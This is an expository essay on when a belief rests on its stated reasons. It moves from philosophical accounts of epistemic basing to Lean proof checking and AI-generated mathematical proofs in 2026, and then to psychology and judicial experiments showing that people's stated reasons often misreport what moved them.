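In 2000, Korcz proposed that a belief rests on a reason if the reason causes it in the right way, or if the person recognises the reason as a good one and this recognition comes from the belief and the reason. Ezekiel fails the second condition because his opinion came from Exidor. The lawyer meets it because he studied the argument. Critics object that joining two unlike conditions with an "or" doesn't explain what basing is. Korcz replies that people do take account of evidence in two ways, sometimes by being moved by it and sometimes by reflecting on it.

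### Dispositional accounts

Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, describes a rival account based on what would happen to the belief if the reason were gone. If a colleague found a fatal flaw in the lawyer's reasoning, the lawyer would still believe in his client's innocence because of the cards. On this account, therefore, his belief does not rest on the reasoning.

The rough version of this test gives the wrong answer when someone has two good reasons, each sufficient for the belief. A woman might believe that a shop is closed because she saw the dark windows and because the owner told her. She would keep the belief if she lost just one of these reasons, so the test implies that it rests on neither. A better version identifies the reasons a person would have to lose together to lose the belief, leaving out any whose loss isn't needed. By this test, the woman's belief rests on both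 reasons, and the lawyer's rests only on the cards.

Bondy also mentions accounts that appeal to what people would say if asked to defend their beliefs. These come close to making a sincere rationale faithful by definition, which is hard to accept. Korcz describes Wiley, who has filled his head with pictures of roadrunners and then sees a blur cross a desert road. He believes he saw a roadrunner because he has learned that a small blur there is probably one. But if asked, he would say he saw the bird clearly, which he did not.

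Jonathan Schaffer imagines an extreme case of this kind of mistake, in which a "debasing demon" leaves people with true beliefs and adequate reasons for them, but secretly makes each belief rest on a bad reason instead. The victims would have valid rationales but could not tell that their beliefs rested on something else.

### Does the lawyer know?

Robert Audi gave three grounds in 1983 for denying that the lawyer's belief is justified. If the cards had gone the other way, the lawyer would have believed, falsely, that his client was guilty. Given the reading he got, he would have believed his client was innocent even if the client had been guilty. And if the cards had pointed to other falsehoods about the crime, such as that the client's spouse did it, he would have believed those too. Audi concluded that only luck saved the lawyer from error.

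Korcz replies that these objections depend on the cards being unreliable. If the cards were completely reliable and the lawyer knew it, the reasoning could add to the justification his belief already had. This change avoids Audi's objections but weakens the example, because the cards would then be a good reason themselves. The lawyer would know his client was innocent without the reasoning, so the example would no longer show that a reason can give someone knowledge when his belief does not rest on it.

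Audi also accused the lawyer of rationalizing. Korcz answers that the lawyer need not be, since he has no doubts about the argument and is not dissatisfied with his original reasons. *A Theory of Rationalization* (2015) proposes a more exact definition. People rationalize a belief they hold if they try to justify it and come to accept the justification as their grounds, when in fact they hold the belief because of something very different. The lawyer meets this definition if he tells himself that the argument is why he believes, but not if he admits that the cards convinced him and that the argument merely proves the same thing.

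Bondy and Carter defend the lawyer up to a point. They argue that he infers his client's innocence from the evidence, and that drawing an inference is enough to make a belief rest on its premises. In their view, a person draws an inference only if they regard their belief in the premises as a good reason for their belief in the conclusion, which the lawyer does and Roderick never does. In a simpler case they offer, brain scientists have tampered with a lawyer so that no evidence about her client's guilt or innocence can affect what she believes. She examines the evidence carefully, sees that it proves him innocent, and believes that he is. Bondy and Carter think she has drawn a normal inference, and they challenge causal theorists to say why the tampering should matter.

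One answer is that the scientists have also stopped evidence of guilt from affecting her belief. If the same careful study had shown that her client was guilty, she would have recognized this and still believed him innocent. Her skill in judging evidence does not control her belief, and such control seems to be a large part of what people want from a belief that rests on reasons.

Even Bondy and Carter conclude only that the belief of Lehrer's lawyer rests on the evidence and is plausibly justified. They accept that it may still not be knowledge. The lawyer could easily have drawn a different card, so his belief could easily have been false, and many philosophers think this rules out knowledge.

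Wallbridge, whom Bondy and Carter cite as a critic of doxastic accounts, doubts that anyone could be in the lawyer's position. Without the cards, the lawyer would have to accept every premise of a proof, see that the premises establish his client's innocence, and still believe that his client is guilty. Wallbridge argues that an attitude that doesn't respond to a recognised proof is more like a wish than a belief, and that somebody who accepts the premises but not the conclusion hasn't seen that it follows.

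Readers may therefore be imagining a more ordinary lawyer without noticing. Perhaps the proof convinces him, but he is in denial until the cards let him admit it. Or perhaps he is too emotional to follow the proof until the cards calm him. In both versions the proof helps to cause his belief, so a causal theorist can agree that he knows. If he believes only because of the cards, he doesn't know. This explains why Lehrer and Goldman could read the same story and disagree, without needing a new account of basing. The claim that such a lawyer is impossible is more doubtful, because it relies on a demanding view of what counts as a belief.

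### What the lawyer's audience can know

The lawyer looked for an argument he could present in court. Suppose a juror hears it, checks each step against the exhibits and is convinced. The argument causes her belief, she regards it as a good reason, and she would change her mind if a witness refuted one of its premises. On all four accounts, her belief rests on the argument. She can know the client is innocent even if the lawyer doesn't.

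The cards did affect whether she heard the argument, since the reading sent the lawyer back to the evidence. But that kind of luck is harmless. A different card might have left her without the proof, but it would not have made the proof misleading. Similarly, a detective who finds a decisive fingerprint by accident can still learn from it who was in the room.

Another juror gets lost halfway through and believes the client is innocent because the lawyer seems so sure. Audi's objections apply to this juror almost unchanged, because the lawyer's confidence comes from the cards. Many real listeners follow some steps themselves and take others on trust. What they know depends on whether the steps they took on trust have independent support.

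Listeners can also misuse a good argument. John Turri describes two jurors with the same four facts, which together make it very likely that Mansour is guilty. Miss Proper sees this and concludes that he is guilty. Miss Improper reaches the same verdict from the same facts, but she thinks they make his guilt likely because she read it in her tea leaves. Her belief rests on good reasons but isn't justified, because a person must also understand why the reasons support the conclusion.

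### Can an invented reason become the real one?

The lawyer's belief does not yet rest on his reasoning, but later it could. On Ye's account, for example, a person can acquire a belief in one way and later base it on a different reason. If the lawyer's feelings about the murders faded, his belief might come to rest on the proof instead of the cards. Some defenders of rationalization think such changes are common and often useful.

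The psychologist Fiery Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, argues that people often act first, then construct beliefs and desires that would have made the action sensible, and adopt them. For example, an infant crawls to the edge of a drop and pulls back by instinct, without any belief that heights are dangerous. The infant can then arrive at that belief by treating the movement as if it had been a reasoned choice. The infant did not pull back because of this belief, but the belief is true and, unlike the instinct, can be used in later reasoning, such as deciding where to put a toy. Cushman thinks that evolution favoured rationalization because instincts, habits and social norms contain useful information that people could not otherwise reason with.

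The benefit depends on whether the action was a good one. Cushman imagines someone who wants cookies, believes they are in the kitchen, and walks into the living room by mistake. To make sense of this, the person would have to decide either that the cookies were in the living room or that they had never wanted any, and either conclusion would be a second mistake. He claims only that rationalization helps on average. Critics think it does more harm, and *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* lists overconfidence, poorer scrutiny of one's own reasoning and less productive discussion with others among its usual effects.

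Summers (2016), in *Post Hoc Ergo Propter Hoc*, defends rationalization because of its effect on later conduct. When people give a reason for something they did, they also endorse it as a good reason in general, which puts them under pressure to act on it consistently. In his example, someone stops eating meat because a best friend did, but cites ethical concerns when asked why. Over time, this person may come to find those concerns compelling and avoid meat because of them.

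The explanation was unfaithful when the vegetarian first gave it, and becoming sincere later does not change why they didn't eat the first steak. But it can become a faithful explanation of what they eat years later. If the friend goes back to eating meat and the vegetarian doesn't, friendship is no longer the reason. The reason might still be habit, so a better test would be to offer the vegetarian meat that raises none of the ethical concerns and see whether they still refuse it.

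## What does a checked proof leave unsaid about how the result was found?

A juror who checks every step of the lawyer's argument can know that the client is innocent, whatever made the lawyer believe it. In mathematics, a program called a proof assistant can now do this checking. It accepts a proof only if every step is valid, and it needs no information about how anyone found the theorem. In late 2026, AI systems produced hundreds of new theorems, many with proofs that a computer could check. Mathematicians then had to work out what they could learn from these proofs besides that the theorems were true.

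### How Lean checks a proof

Many of these AI systems wrote their proofs for a proof assistant called Lean. A user writes a statement in Lean's formal language and then supplies a proof term, an expression that works like a small program. For example, a proof of "if p, then q" is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. Every expression in Lean has a type, and the type of a proof term is the statement it proves. Checking a proof therefore means checking that the term has the right type, as Lean's tutorial *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* explains.

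People rarely write long proof terms by hand. They usually give commands called tactics, which build the term for them. The result then goes to the kernel, a small program that only checks terms. According to Lean's reference manual, bugs in tactics do not threaten the soundness of the system, because the kernel checks every term they produce. A tactic may make many failed attempts before it finds a term that works, but the kernel receives only that term. Rocq, another proof assistant, also separates tactics from the kernel in this way.

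Here are two proofs of the statement "if p and q are both true, then p or q is true", in which ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and → means "if … then":

```
theorem via_p (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → p ∨ q := fun h => Or.inl h.left
theorem via_q (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → p ∨ q := fun h => Or.inr h.right
```

The proofs via_p and via_q both start from h, a proof of "p and q", and conclude "p or q". The first uses only the left half of h, which proves p, and the second uses only the right half, which proves q. If p is "it is raining" and q is "it is cold", one person infers "it is raining or cold" from the rain, and another infers it from the cold.

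### Why Lean treats the two proofs as equal

Lean's kernel treats via_p and via_q as the same thing, so Lean accepts that they are equal without further argument. This rule, called proof irrelevance, applies to any two proofs of the same statement. According to the tutorial, proofs "carry no information beyond the fact that p is true".

A user can still print and read either term, but nothing Lean calculates later can depend on which one it was. Suppose a function could return 0 for a proof of "p or q" that went through p, and 1 for a proof that went through q. Because via_p and via_q are equal, the function would have to return the same number for both, and 0 would equal 1. Lean therefore forbids functions, with narrow exceptions, from using a proof to choose between pieces of data. Lean's reference manual adds that compiled programs contain no proofs. Anyone who needs to know later whether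 it was the rain or the cold has to include that in the result.

Some proof assistants don't store the steps of a proof. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, defends a design that goes back to the computer scientist Robin Milner, in which "theorem" is a protected data type that only the rules of inference, implemented in the kernel, can create. Anything of that type must have a proof, so the computer can discard each step after carrying it out. Paulson considers stored proofs a useless burden. Their supporters value them because a second program can recheck them, but he knows of no case in which a second program caught an error that the kernel had missed.

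In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a slightly outdated version of nanoda, an independent checker. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) traced this to two unrelated bugs, one in each program. He still thinks independent checkers are worth using if people keep them up to date, since the invalid proof had to exploit both bugs to pass both checkers.

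The soundness error of a proof checker is very small in practice but not zero. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean came with four extra kernels by October. The AI model Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved it consistent under close human supervision.

### Archimedes' lever

A published proof can have almost nothing in common with the reasoning that led to the theorem. In the third century BC, Archimedes explained in a letter to Eratosthenes, now known as *The Method*, that he had found several theorems by imagining shapes balanced on a lever. He didn't regard this as proof, so he proved the theorems by geometry. Modern scholars knew little of the letter's contents until 1906, when Johan Ludvig Heiberg read it beneath the text of a medieval prayer book in Constantinople.

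One of the theorems gives the area between a parabola and a line that crosses it. In modern notation, one example is the area under the curve y = x(1 − x) between x = 0 and x = 1, which can be compared with the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). A vertical slice at x has length x in the triangle and x(1 − x) under the curve.

The slices can be balanced on a lever with its pivot at x = 1. The triangle's slice lies 1 − x from the pivot, so its turning effect is x(1 − x). The slice under the curve has the same turning effect if it hangs 1 from the pivot on the other side. All the slices under the curve, hung there together, therefore balance the whole triangle. The triangle has area 1/2 and its centre of gravity is 1/3 from the pivot, so the area under the curve is 1/2 × 1/3, or 1/6.

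Archimedes' geometrical proof, in his *Quadrature of the Parabola*, doesn't use a lever. It starts with the largest triangle that fits between the curve and the line, which has an area of 1/8. It then fits smaller triangles into the remaining gaps, round after round, and each round adds a quarter of the area added by the previous one. The total approaches 1/8 × 4/3, or 1/6. Archimedes then showed that the area could be neither larger nor smaller than this.

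An argument of this last kind works only for someone who already has a figure to test, and Archimedes had found his using the lever. He remarked in the letter that a proof is easier to find once the mechanical method has given some knowledge of the answer. The seventeenth-century mathematician John Wallis, who had the proofs but not the letter, suspected Archimedes of deliberately hiding how he had found his results.

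### Checking the answer or checking the run

Programmers separate checking an answer from finding it to protect themselves against bugs. A certifying algorithm returns an answer along with evidence, called a certificate, which a much simpler program can check. Ross McConnell, Kurt Mehlhorn and colleagues collected many examples in their survey *Certifying Algorithms* (2011).

One example concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. A graph is two-colourable if every point can be coloured red or blue so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Suppose the lines are A–B, B–C, C–D, D–A and D–E. A program answers that the graph is two-colourable, and its certificate is a colouring with A, C and E red and B and D blue. The checker confirms that each of the five lines joins a red point to a blue one.

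With the line E–A added, the program reports that the graph is not two-colourable and gives the cycle A–D–E–A as its certificate. Colours must alternate along a cycle, so after an odd number of lines, A would need the opposite colour from the one it started with. The checker only has to confirm that the three lines exist and form a cycle, and that three is odd. Every graph has either a valid two-colouring or an odd cycle, so a correct program can always supply one certificate or the other.

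As with the product of two grids, a user can check the colouring without trusting the program or knowing how it found the answer. The certificate does not show that the program will be right about the next graph, but a user who runs the checker every time does not need that guarantee, because the checker will reject any wrong answer.

Cryptographers have built systems that check the program's run instead. A proof of computation lets one computer show another that a given program produces a given output from a given input. Suppose the program starts with 3 and repeatedly doubles the number and adds 1, which gives 3, 7, 15, 31. A correct record follows that rule at every step, so a record that ends in 33 must break it somewhere.

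The verifier needs to find the mistake without repeating the whole run. The prover therefore encodes the record as a polynomial and commits to it, and the verifier tests it at random points. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so a single false entry changes the encoding almost everywhere, and a few random tests will probably expose it.

Certificates and proofs of computation protect against different failures. If a buggy program answered that the original five-line graph was not two-colourable, a proof of computation could show that the program gives that answer. A certificate checker would reject the answer, because the graph has no odd cycle. But a certificate would not help Ben, the loan applicant who qualifies under the income rule but not the postcode rule. If the bank published its income rule as a program and attached a proof of computation to every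 decision, he could tell from the proof attached to Ana's approval that the bank had applied that rule to her.

A proof of computation could establish that a specific language model turned a specific prompt into "95". The record behind the proof would be an enormous list of multiplications and additions. Someone would still have to find the rough estimate of the sum and the last-digit lookup in that list, as Lindsey and colleagues did for 36 + 59.

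### The AI proofs of 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or partial results for 372 open problems. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, reports that about 45% of the papers have Lean code. Other counts are lower, such as about a third in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. OpenAI soon withdrew three papers, none of which had come with Lean code, because of a sign error.

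OpenAI disclosed little about how the model had found the results. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the release included summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results, and the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, note that OpenAI published prompts only for the same ten results. They also object to calling the summaries, which compress the model's attempts, "reasoning traces". For nearly all the results, mathematicians had a finished paper, sometimes with code, but no account of the search.

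The model had tried about 4,000 problems and made progress on roughly 9% of them. That rate matters to anyone deciding whether to give it another problem.

Some of the papers contain a strategy that people could use. One concerns whether an algorithm can determine if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions. They had hoped to extend the result to fractions by using a certain kind of formula to define the whole numbers within the fractions, but nobody could find one. Leech and colleagues explain that the model's proof does not use such a definition. A reader can learn from the proof how to get around the obstacle without knowing what led the model to try that approach.

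Other papers were much harder to learn from. The release included a proof, with Lean code, of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems are hard to find. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years. Her husband published her first reactions in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She said that the proof used "a completely new bizarre code" and that the paper relied on earlier work without discussing why known impossibility results didn't rule this out. She had to ask another AI model what one central component was supposed to achieve, and the model combined claims from all over the paper to answer. She still thought there might be a proof based on a more natural code. Aaronson wrote that apparently almost none of the new proofs were yet understood by anyone.

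On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, hours apart. The problem concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The formulas for larger grids have many more terms, but the determinant has a shortcut whose number of additions and multiplications grows only as a polynomial in the grid's width, n. In 1979, Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut.

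Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, compares the two results. Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs at least exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations, for some positive constant c, while OpenAI's has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds grow faster than every polynomial, because n^k equals exp(k log n), where the power of log n is only 1.

Someone who only wants to know whether Valiant was right can use either proof, and Lean would treat two proofs of that bare statement as equal. A complexity theorist would still distinguish them, because Anthropic's bound is stronger and the arguments differ. The science reporter 张 writes in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (2026) that the proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) puts Anthropic's formal proof at 73,000 lines of Lean and OpenAI's at 440,000. 张 also reports that Tom Gur, a researcher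 at Cambridge, thinks the work goes far beyond the techniques mathematicians had before and provides powerful tools whose range they have yet to explore.

Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that Anthropic credited an internal research version of Claude with finding the result, writing the 70-page paper and producing the formal proof. Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation. This account identifies who did the work, but not which approaches Claude abandoned or what suggested the one that succeeded.

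Some formal proofs are too long for anyone to read. Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how prime numbers are spread out. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) gives the proof's length as 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading one line a second, day and night, would take more than 200 days. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that people rushing to check the proof turned to con-leche, the kernel whose development he had supervised.

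### When the paper and the code differ

Lean's guide to validating proofs warns that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement people intended. Xena illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A straightforward way to write this in Lean lets a, b and c be any natural numbers. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so the resulting statement is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

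A slip that makes the formal statement false is harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement, but one that makes it too easy is more dangerous. Suppose somebody wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but defines "prime" so that it covers every whole number above 1. Any even number n above 2 is then 2 + (n − 2), and the kernel will accept a proof of one or two lines. An expert would soon notice this mistake, but some statements depend on a great many definitions. Xena cites a formal version of the Hodge conjecture that takes more than 10,000 lines just to state.

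A successful proof is some evidence that the statement is right. The company Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. Xena's post argues that the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's code proves it. This is persuasive for errors that would leave a real group off the list, because the theorem would then be false and could not be proved. It is weaker for errors that make a definition too broad.

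The mismatch in OpenAI's release was often simpler. Xena found that in about 38 of 290 results with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did. For example, one paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4.

Even when a paper and its Lean code state the same theorem, they may prove it differently. Lean's kernel checks only the code and accepts any correct proof of the statement, so a step in the paper could be wrong even though the theorem is true and the code is correct. This matters little to someone who only wants to use the theorem, but a mathematician who studies the paper to learn a technique is relying on prose that Lean hasn't checked. Someone has to compare the paper with the code, lemma by lemma. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection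 of AI-written formalisations, displays statements from papers beside their Lean versions and warns that people still need to verify the match.

### Proofs that convince without explaining

A reader can follow every line of a proof and still not see why the theorem is true. A standard example is the proof by induction that the whole numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2. The formula is right for n = 1, since 1 × 2/2 = 1. If it is right for some n, then adding n + 1 to the sum gives n(n + 1)/2 + (n + 1), which equals (n + 1)(n + 2)/2, so the formula is also right for n + 1. It is therefore right for every n.

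Another way to prove the formula is to write the sum from 1 to n forwards, then backwards underneath. Each of the n columns adds up to n + 1, so twice the sum is n(n + 1), and the sum is n(n + 1)/2. In 1989 the education researcher Gila Hanna used this proof and the proof by induction to distinguish proofs that also explain from proofs that only prove. Adding the columns shows how to get the formula, which someone must already have to prove it by induction.

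The philosopher Marc Lange argued in 2009 that inductive proofs generally do not explain. Instead of starting at n = 1, we could equally well check a formula for n = 5 and then show that it carries over to the next number up and the next number down. If the usual proof explains why the formula holds, its truth for 1 helps explain its truth for 5. The proof starting from 5 would then make its truth for 5 help explain its truth for 1, and explanations should not be circular. A defender of induction can reply that the two proofs are not equally good, because starting from 5 takes an extra step for no benefit. "Explanatory" may also only describe what a particular reader finds illuminating, which would make it closer to "plausible" than to "valid".

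An explanatory proof need not describe how anyone found the theorem. Somebody might notice the pattern in 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, guess the formula, and think of the columns a week later. The columns explain why the formula is true, but that person came to believe it because of the pattern. Archimedes' lever argument, which he refused to count as a proof, arguably makes the area easier to understand than his proof does.

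Formal checking can also help people understand a proof. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) contrasts Thomas Hales, who wanted a formal proof to convince the world he was right about the densest way to pack spheres, with Peter Scholze, who wanted one to convince himself. Scholze had lingering doubts about a difficult theorem of his own. According to a presentation from Lean (2026), Johan Commelin's team verified the proof and simplified it without fully understanding it. Scholze said Lean had helped in "navigating through the thick jungle that this proof is".

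Those simplifications came from people who had to work through the proof themselves. Quanta Magazine reports that a group of Anthropic's AI agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in September 2026, and that by November they could do it in 30 hours. Nobody has to understand the proof for the formalisation to succeed. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports large-scale formalisation in principle but warns that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

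## Do people's stated reasons, and judges' in particular, report what moved them?

A checked proof doesn't show how it was found. If a person found it, colleagues can ask, but they may not learn much. The mathematician Henri Poincaré recalled that one of his discoveries came to him as he stepped onto an omnibus, and that nothing in his earlier thoughts seemed to have led to it. People give much fuller answers about ordinary choices, such as why they preferred one product to another. Psychologists have tested those answers with interventions, and many turned out to be wrong.

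In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a much-debated review of experiments on this question, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argue that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments and choices. In their view, people who explain a choice are mostly working out what would plausibly lead someone to make it, as an onlooker might. The explanation tends to be right if the real cause is noticeable and is the sort of thing people expect to matter.

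### Stockings, detergent and two cords

In one of their own experiments, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The four pairs were identical, but people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had made a difference.

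In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later answered questions such as "name a detergent". Some had learned the pair "ocean–moon", which was meant to make them think of Tide. On average, eight such pairs doubled the frequency of the intended answers, from 10% to 20%. The students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they hardly ever gave them as reasons. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. Both reasons could be true and sensible, but neither explains why students who had learned "ocean–moon" thought of Tide more often.

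In an older experiment, from 1931, Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. One solution was to fasten a weight to a cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging as he walked past, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third reported that his hint had helped, even after persistent questioning. Maier also showed some people a useless hint first, by twirling a weight on a cord. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the useful one had played any part.

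Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are less likely to help a stranger in distress when others are present, but the participants in their experiments insisted that the others had not influenced them. When Latané and Darley described the experiments to outsiders, the outsiders also predicted that the presence of others would make no difference. An outsider could therefore have guessed what the participants reported.

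Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report. They also found that several of the experiments used unsuitable statistical tests. A reanalysis of one related study showed that people did have some access to their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they chose situations where they expected people to be mistaken, but added that their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

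The stocking experiment shows that position influenced the group, but not which shoppers it influenced, since some of those who chose the pair on the right would have chosen it in any position. A shopper who said that this pair felt softer may also have been partly right. Perhaps people inspect the goods from left to right and the last pair feels best, so that position affects the choice by changing how the stockings feel. The shopper would then have reported the immediate cause correctly but missed the effect of position behind it.

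Researchers who ask people to think aloud distinguish between reporting thoughts as they occur while solving a problem and reconstructing the origin of an idea afterwards, as Maier's participants had to do. The evidence against people's explanations of past choices therefore does not automatically apply to what they say while working.

A more modest version of Nisbett and Wilson's claim has held up better than the sweeping one. *Self-Knowledge*, a later review, distinguishes two reasons why people fail to understand themselves. They may be motivated to keep something out of mind, or they may lack access to part of their mental processing. The second kind of failure requires no wish to deceive, and the shoppers had nothing to gain by denying that position affected their choices.

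### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to find false explanations from individuals rather than groups. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, they showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. The experimenter then gave them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter secretly handed over the other photograph instead.

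The researchers analysed 354 switched rounds, after excluding two people who had seen through the trick. Participants noticed 46 of the switches (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% even counting those they identified in interviews afterwards. Switches were no easier to detect when the two faces looked less alike. Johansson and colleagues call the effect choice blindness.

Most participants went on to explain a choice they had not made. Some cited a feature that only the substituted face had. One participant who had chosen a blonde gave the woman's dark hair as the reason, which cannot have been why they made the original choice. Others gave reasons that fitted their original choice, such as a smile, when the woman in the substituted photograph looked solemn. These participants seem to have remembered something about their actual preference.

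Independent raters compared explanations from switched rounds with explanations from ordinary ones and found no difference in length, emotion, detail or confidence. People explaining the wrong photograph sound as fluent and confident as people explaining the right one, so fluency and confidence are poor evidence that somebody is reporting a real reason. The result does not show that the ordinary explanations are invented too, though Johansson and colleagues note that a radical reading would cast suspicion on them. If true and invented explanations look alike, their appearance is not evidence either way, and the ordinary ones may still be mostly true.

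The trick worked on people who had no reason to expect it, and the researchers had no doubt that most would have spotted the switches if told to look for them. People may also pay little attention to a choice between two strangers' faces. But the effect extends beyond photographs. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) switched jams and teas, and people detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

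An invented reason can also affect what people do next. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues switched the face people had chosen for the one they had rejected, then had them choose again or rate the faces. People's later choices and ratings moved towards the rejected face. The reasons they gave may have been false about their first choice but closer to the truth about their second, as with the vegetarian who gradually comes to care about the ethics of eating meat.

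The best-known invented explanation comes from a patient called P.S., whom the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux studied in the 1970s. Surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of his brain to treat his epilepsy. The researchers showed a chicken claw to the left half, which controlled his speech and right hand, and a snowy scene to the right half, which controlled his left hand. He then pointed to related pictures, a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left.

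The shovel was a sensible match for the snow, but the speaking half of P.S.'s brain had not seen any snow. When Gazzaniga and LeDoux asked about his choices, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out a chicken shed. Gazzaniga later named the process that constructs such accounts "the interpreter" and located it in the left half of the brain. Few people have had this operation, and their brains were unusual even before it, so P.S.'s case alone is weak evidence about everyone else. The choice blindness experiments are better evidence about people in general because their participants were ordinary adults.

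### The judge's hunch

Judges might report their reasons more accurately than shoppers do, because they explain decisions for a living, in writing, and after hearing arguments about which reasons should count. But some of the strongest doubts have come from judges. Joseph Hutcheson, a federal judge in Texas, wrote in 1929 that he would brood over a difficult case and wait for a hunch about the right outcome. He looked for legal reasons only afterward, to justify the hunch to himself and get it past his critics.

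Jerome Frank, a lawyer who later became a federal judge, argued similarly in *Law and the Modern Mind* (1930) that judges, like other people, usually start with a conclusion and then look for premises to support it. Hutcheson and Frank belonged to the legal realist movement, which held that policy, morality and personality, as well as legal rules, influence judgments. Formalists hold that judges reach decisions by applying the rules.

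People often forget Frank's qualification that a judge who cannot find acceptable arguments for a conclusion will normally abandon it and try another. Legal reasons then affect the decision even though the hunch came first, because they rule out conclusions the judge cannot justify. In such a case, "I ruled this way because the precedent allowed it" is incomplete but not simply false. If Frank is right, changing the precedent should change some of the decisions, which researchers can test.

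### One appeal, two defendants

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) ran such a test with 32 US federal judges (later papers count 31). Each judge had 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real war crimes case from the former Yugoslavia. A senior officer had supplied an army that committed atrocities. The legal question was whether he could be guilty of aiding those crimes without having specifically directed his help towards them.

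The researchers varied the precedent and the defendant independently. Some judges received an earlier decision that supported the conviction because it did not require specific direction, while others received one that did require it. The defendant was either Ante Horvat, who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, who showed no remorse and ridiculed the tribunal. According to Spamann and Klöhn, these differences between the defendants had no legal bearing on the appeal.

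The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but they upheld the two defendants' convictions at rates that differed by 45 percentage points. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, but never the defendants' traits. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, count references to precedent in 61% of those written reasons.

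No reader could identify the judges who had been influenced, but the results imply that there were many. If a group upholds one defendant's conviction 45 percentage points more often than the other's, at least 45% of its members would have ruled differently with the other defendant. The precedent's average effect of zero could mean that it influenced nobody, or that it moved some judges one way and some the other.

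Each of the four groups had only about eight judges, so the true gap could be much smaller than 45 points. The precedent was deliberately weak, and the judges were free to depart from it. Posner and Saran also question whether the traits were entirely irrelevant, since a judge might treat remorse as a clue to the defendant's intent at the time. Three judges voted to reverse the conviction after writing reasons that seemed to support upholding it. If they marked the wrong answer, correcting their votes would change the percentages significantly in a sample this small.

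### More judges and a car accident

A larger study had a similar but less dramatic result. In *Judges in the Lab*, Spamann and colleagues (2021) gave an international criminal appeal to 299 judges in Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States. They varied the precedent and two irrelevant factors, the defendant's appeal to sympathy and a suggested length of sentence. The effect of the precedent was barely detectable. They estimated that it was smaller than the effects of the irrelevant factors, but could not rule out that it was slightly larger.

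The computers in that study also logged which documents the judges used. The judges' document use and written reasons varied from country to country, but not between common-law systems, where precedent is traditionally a source of law, and civil-law systems, which rely more on codes. A log can show that a judge opened a precedent before citing it, but not that reading it changed the decision.

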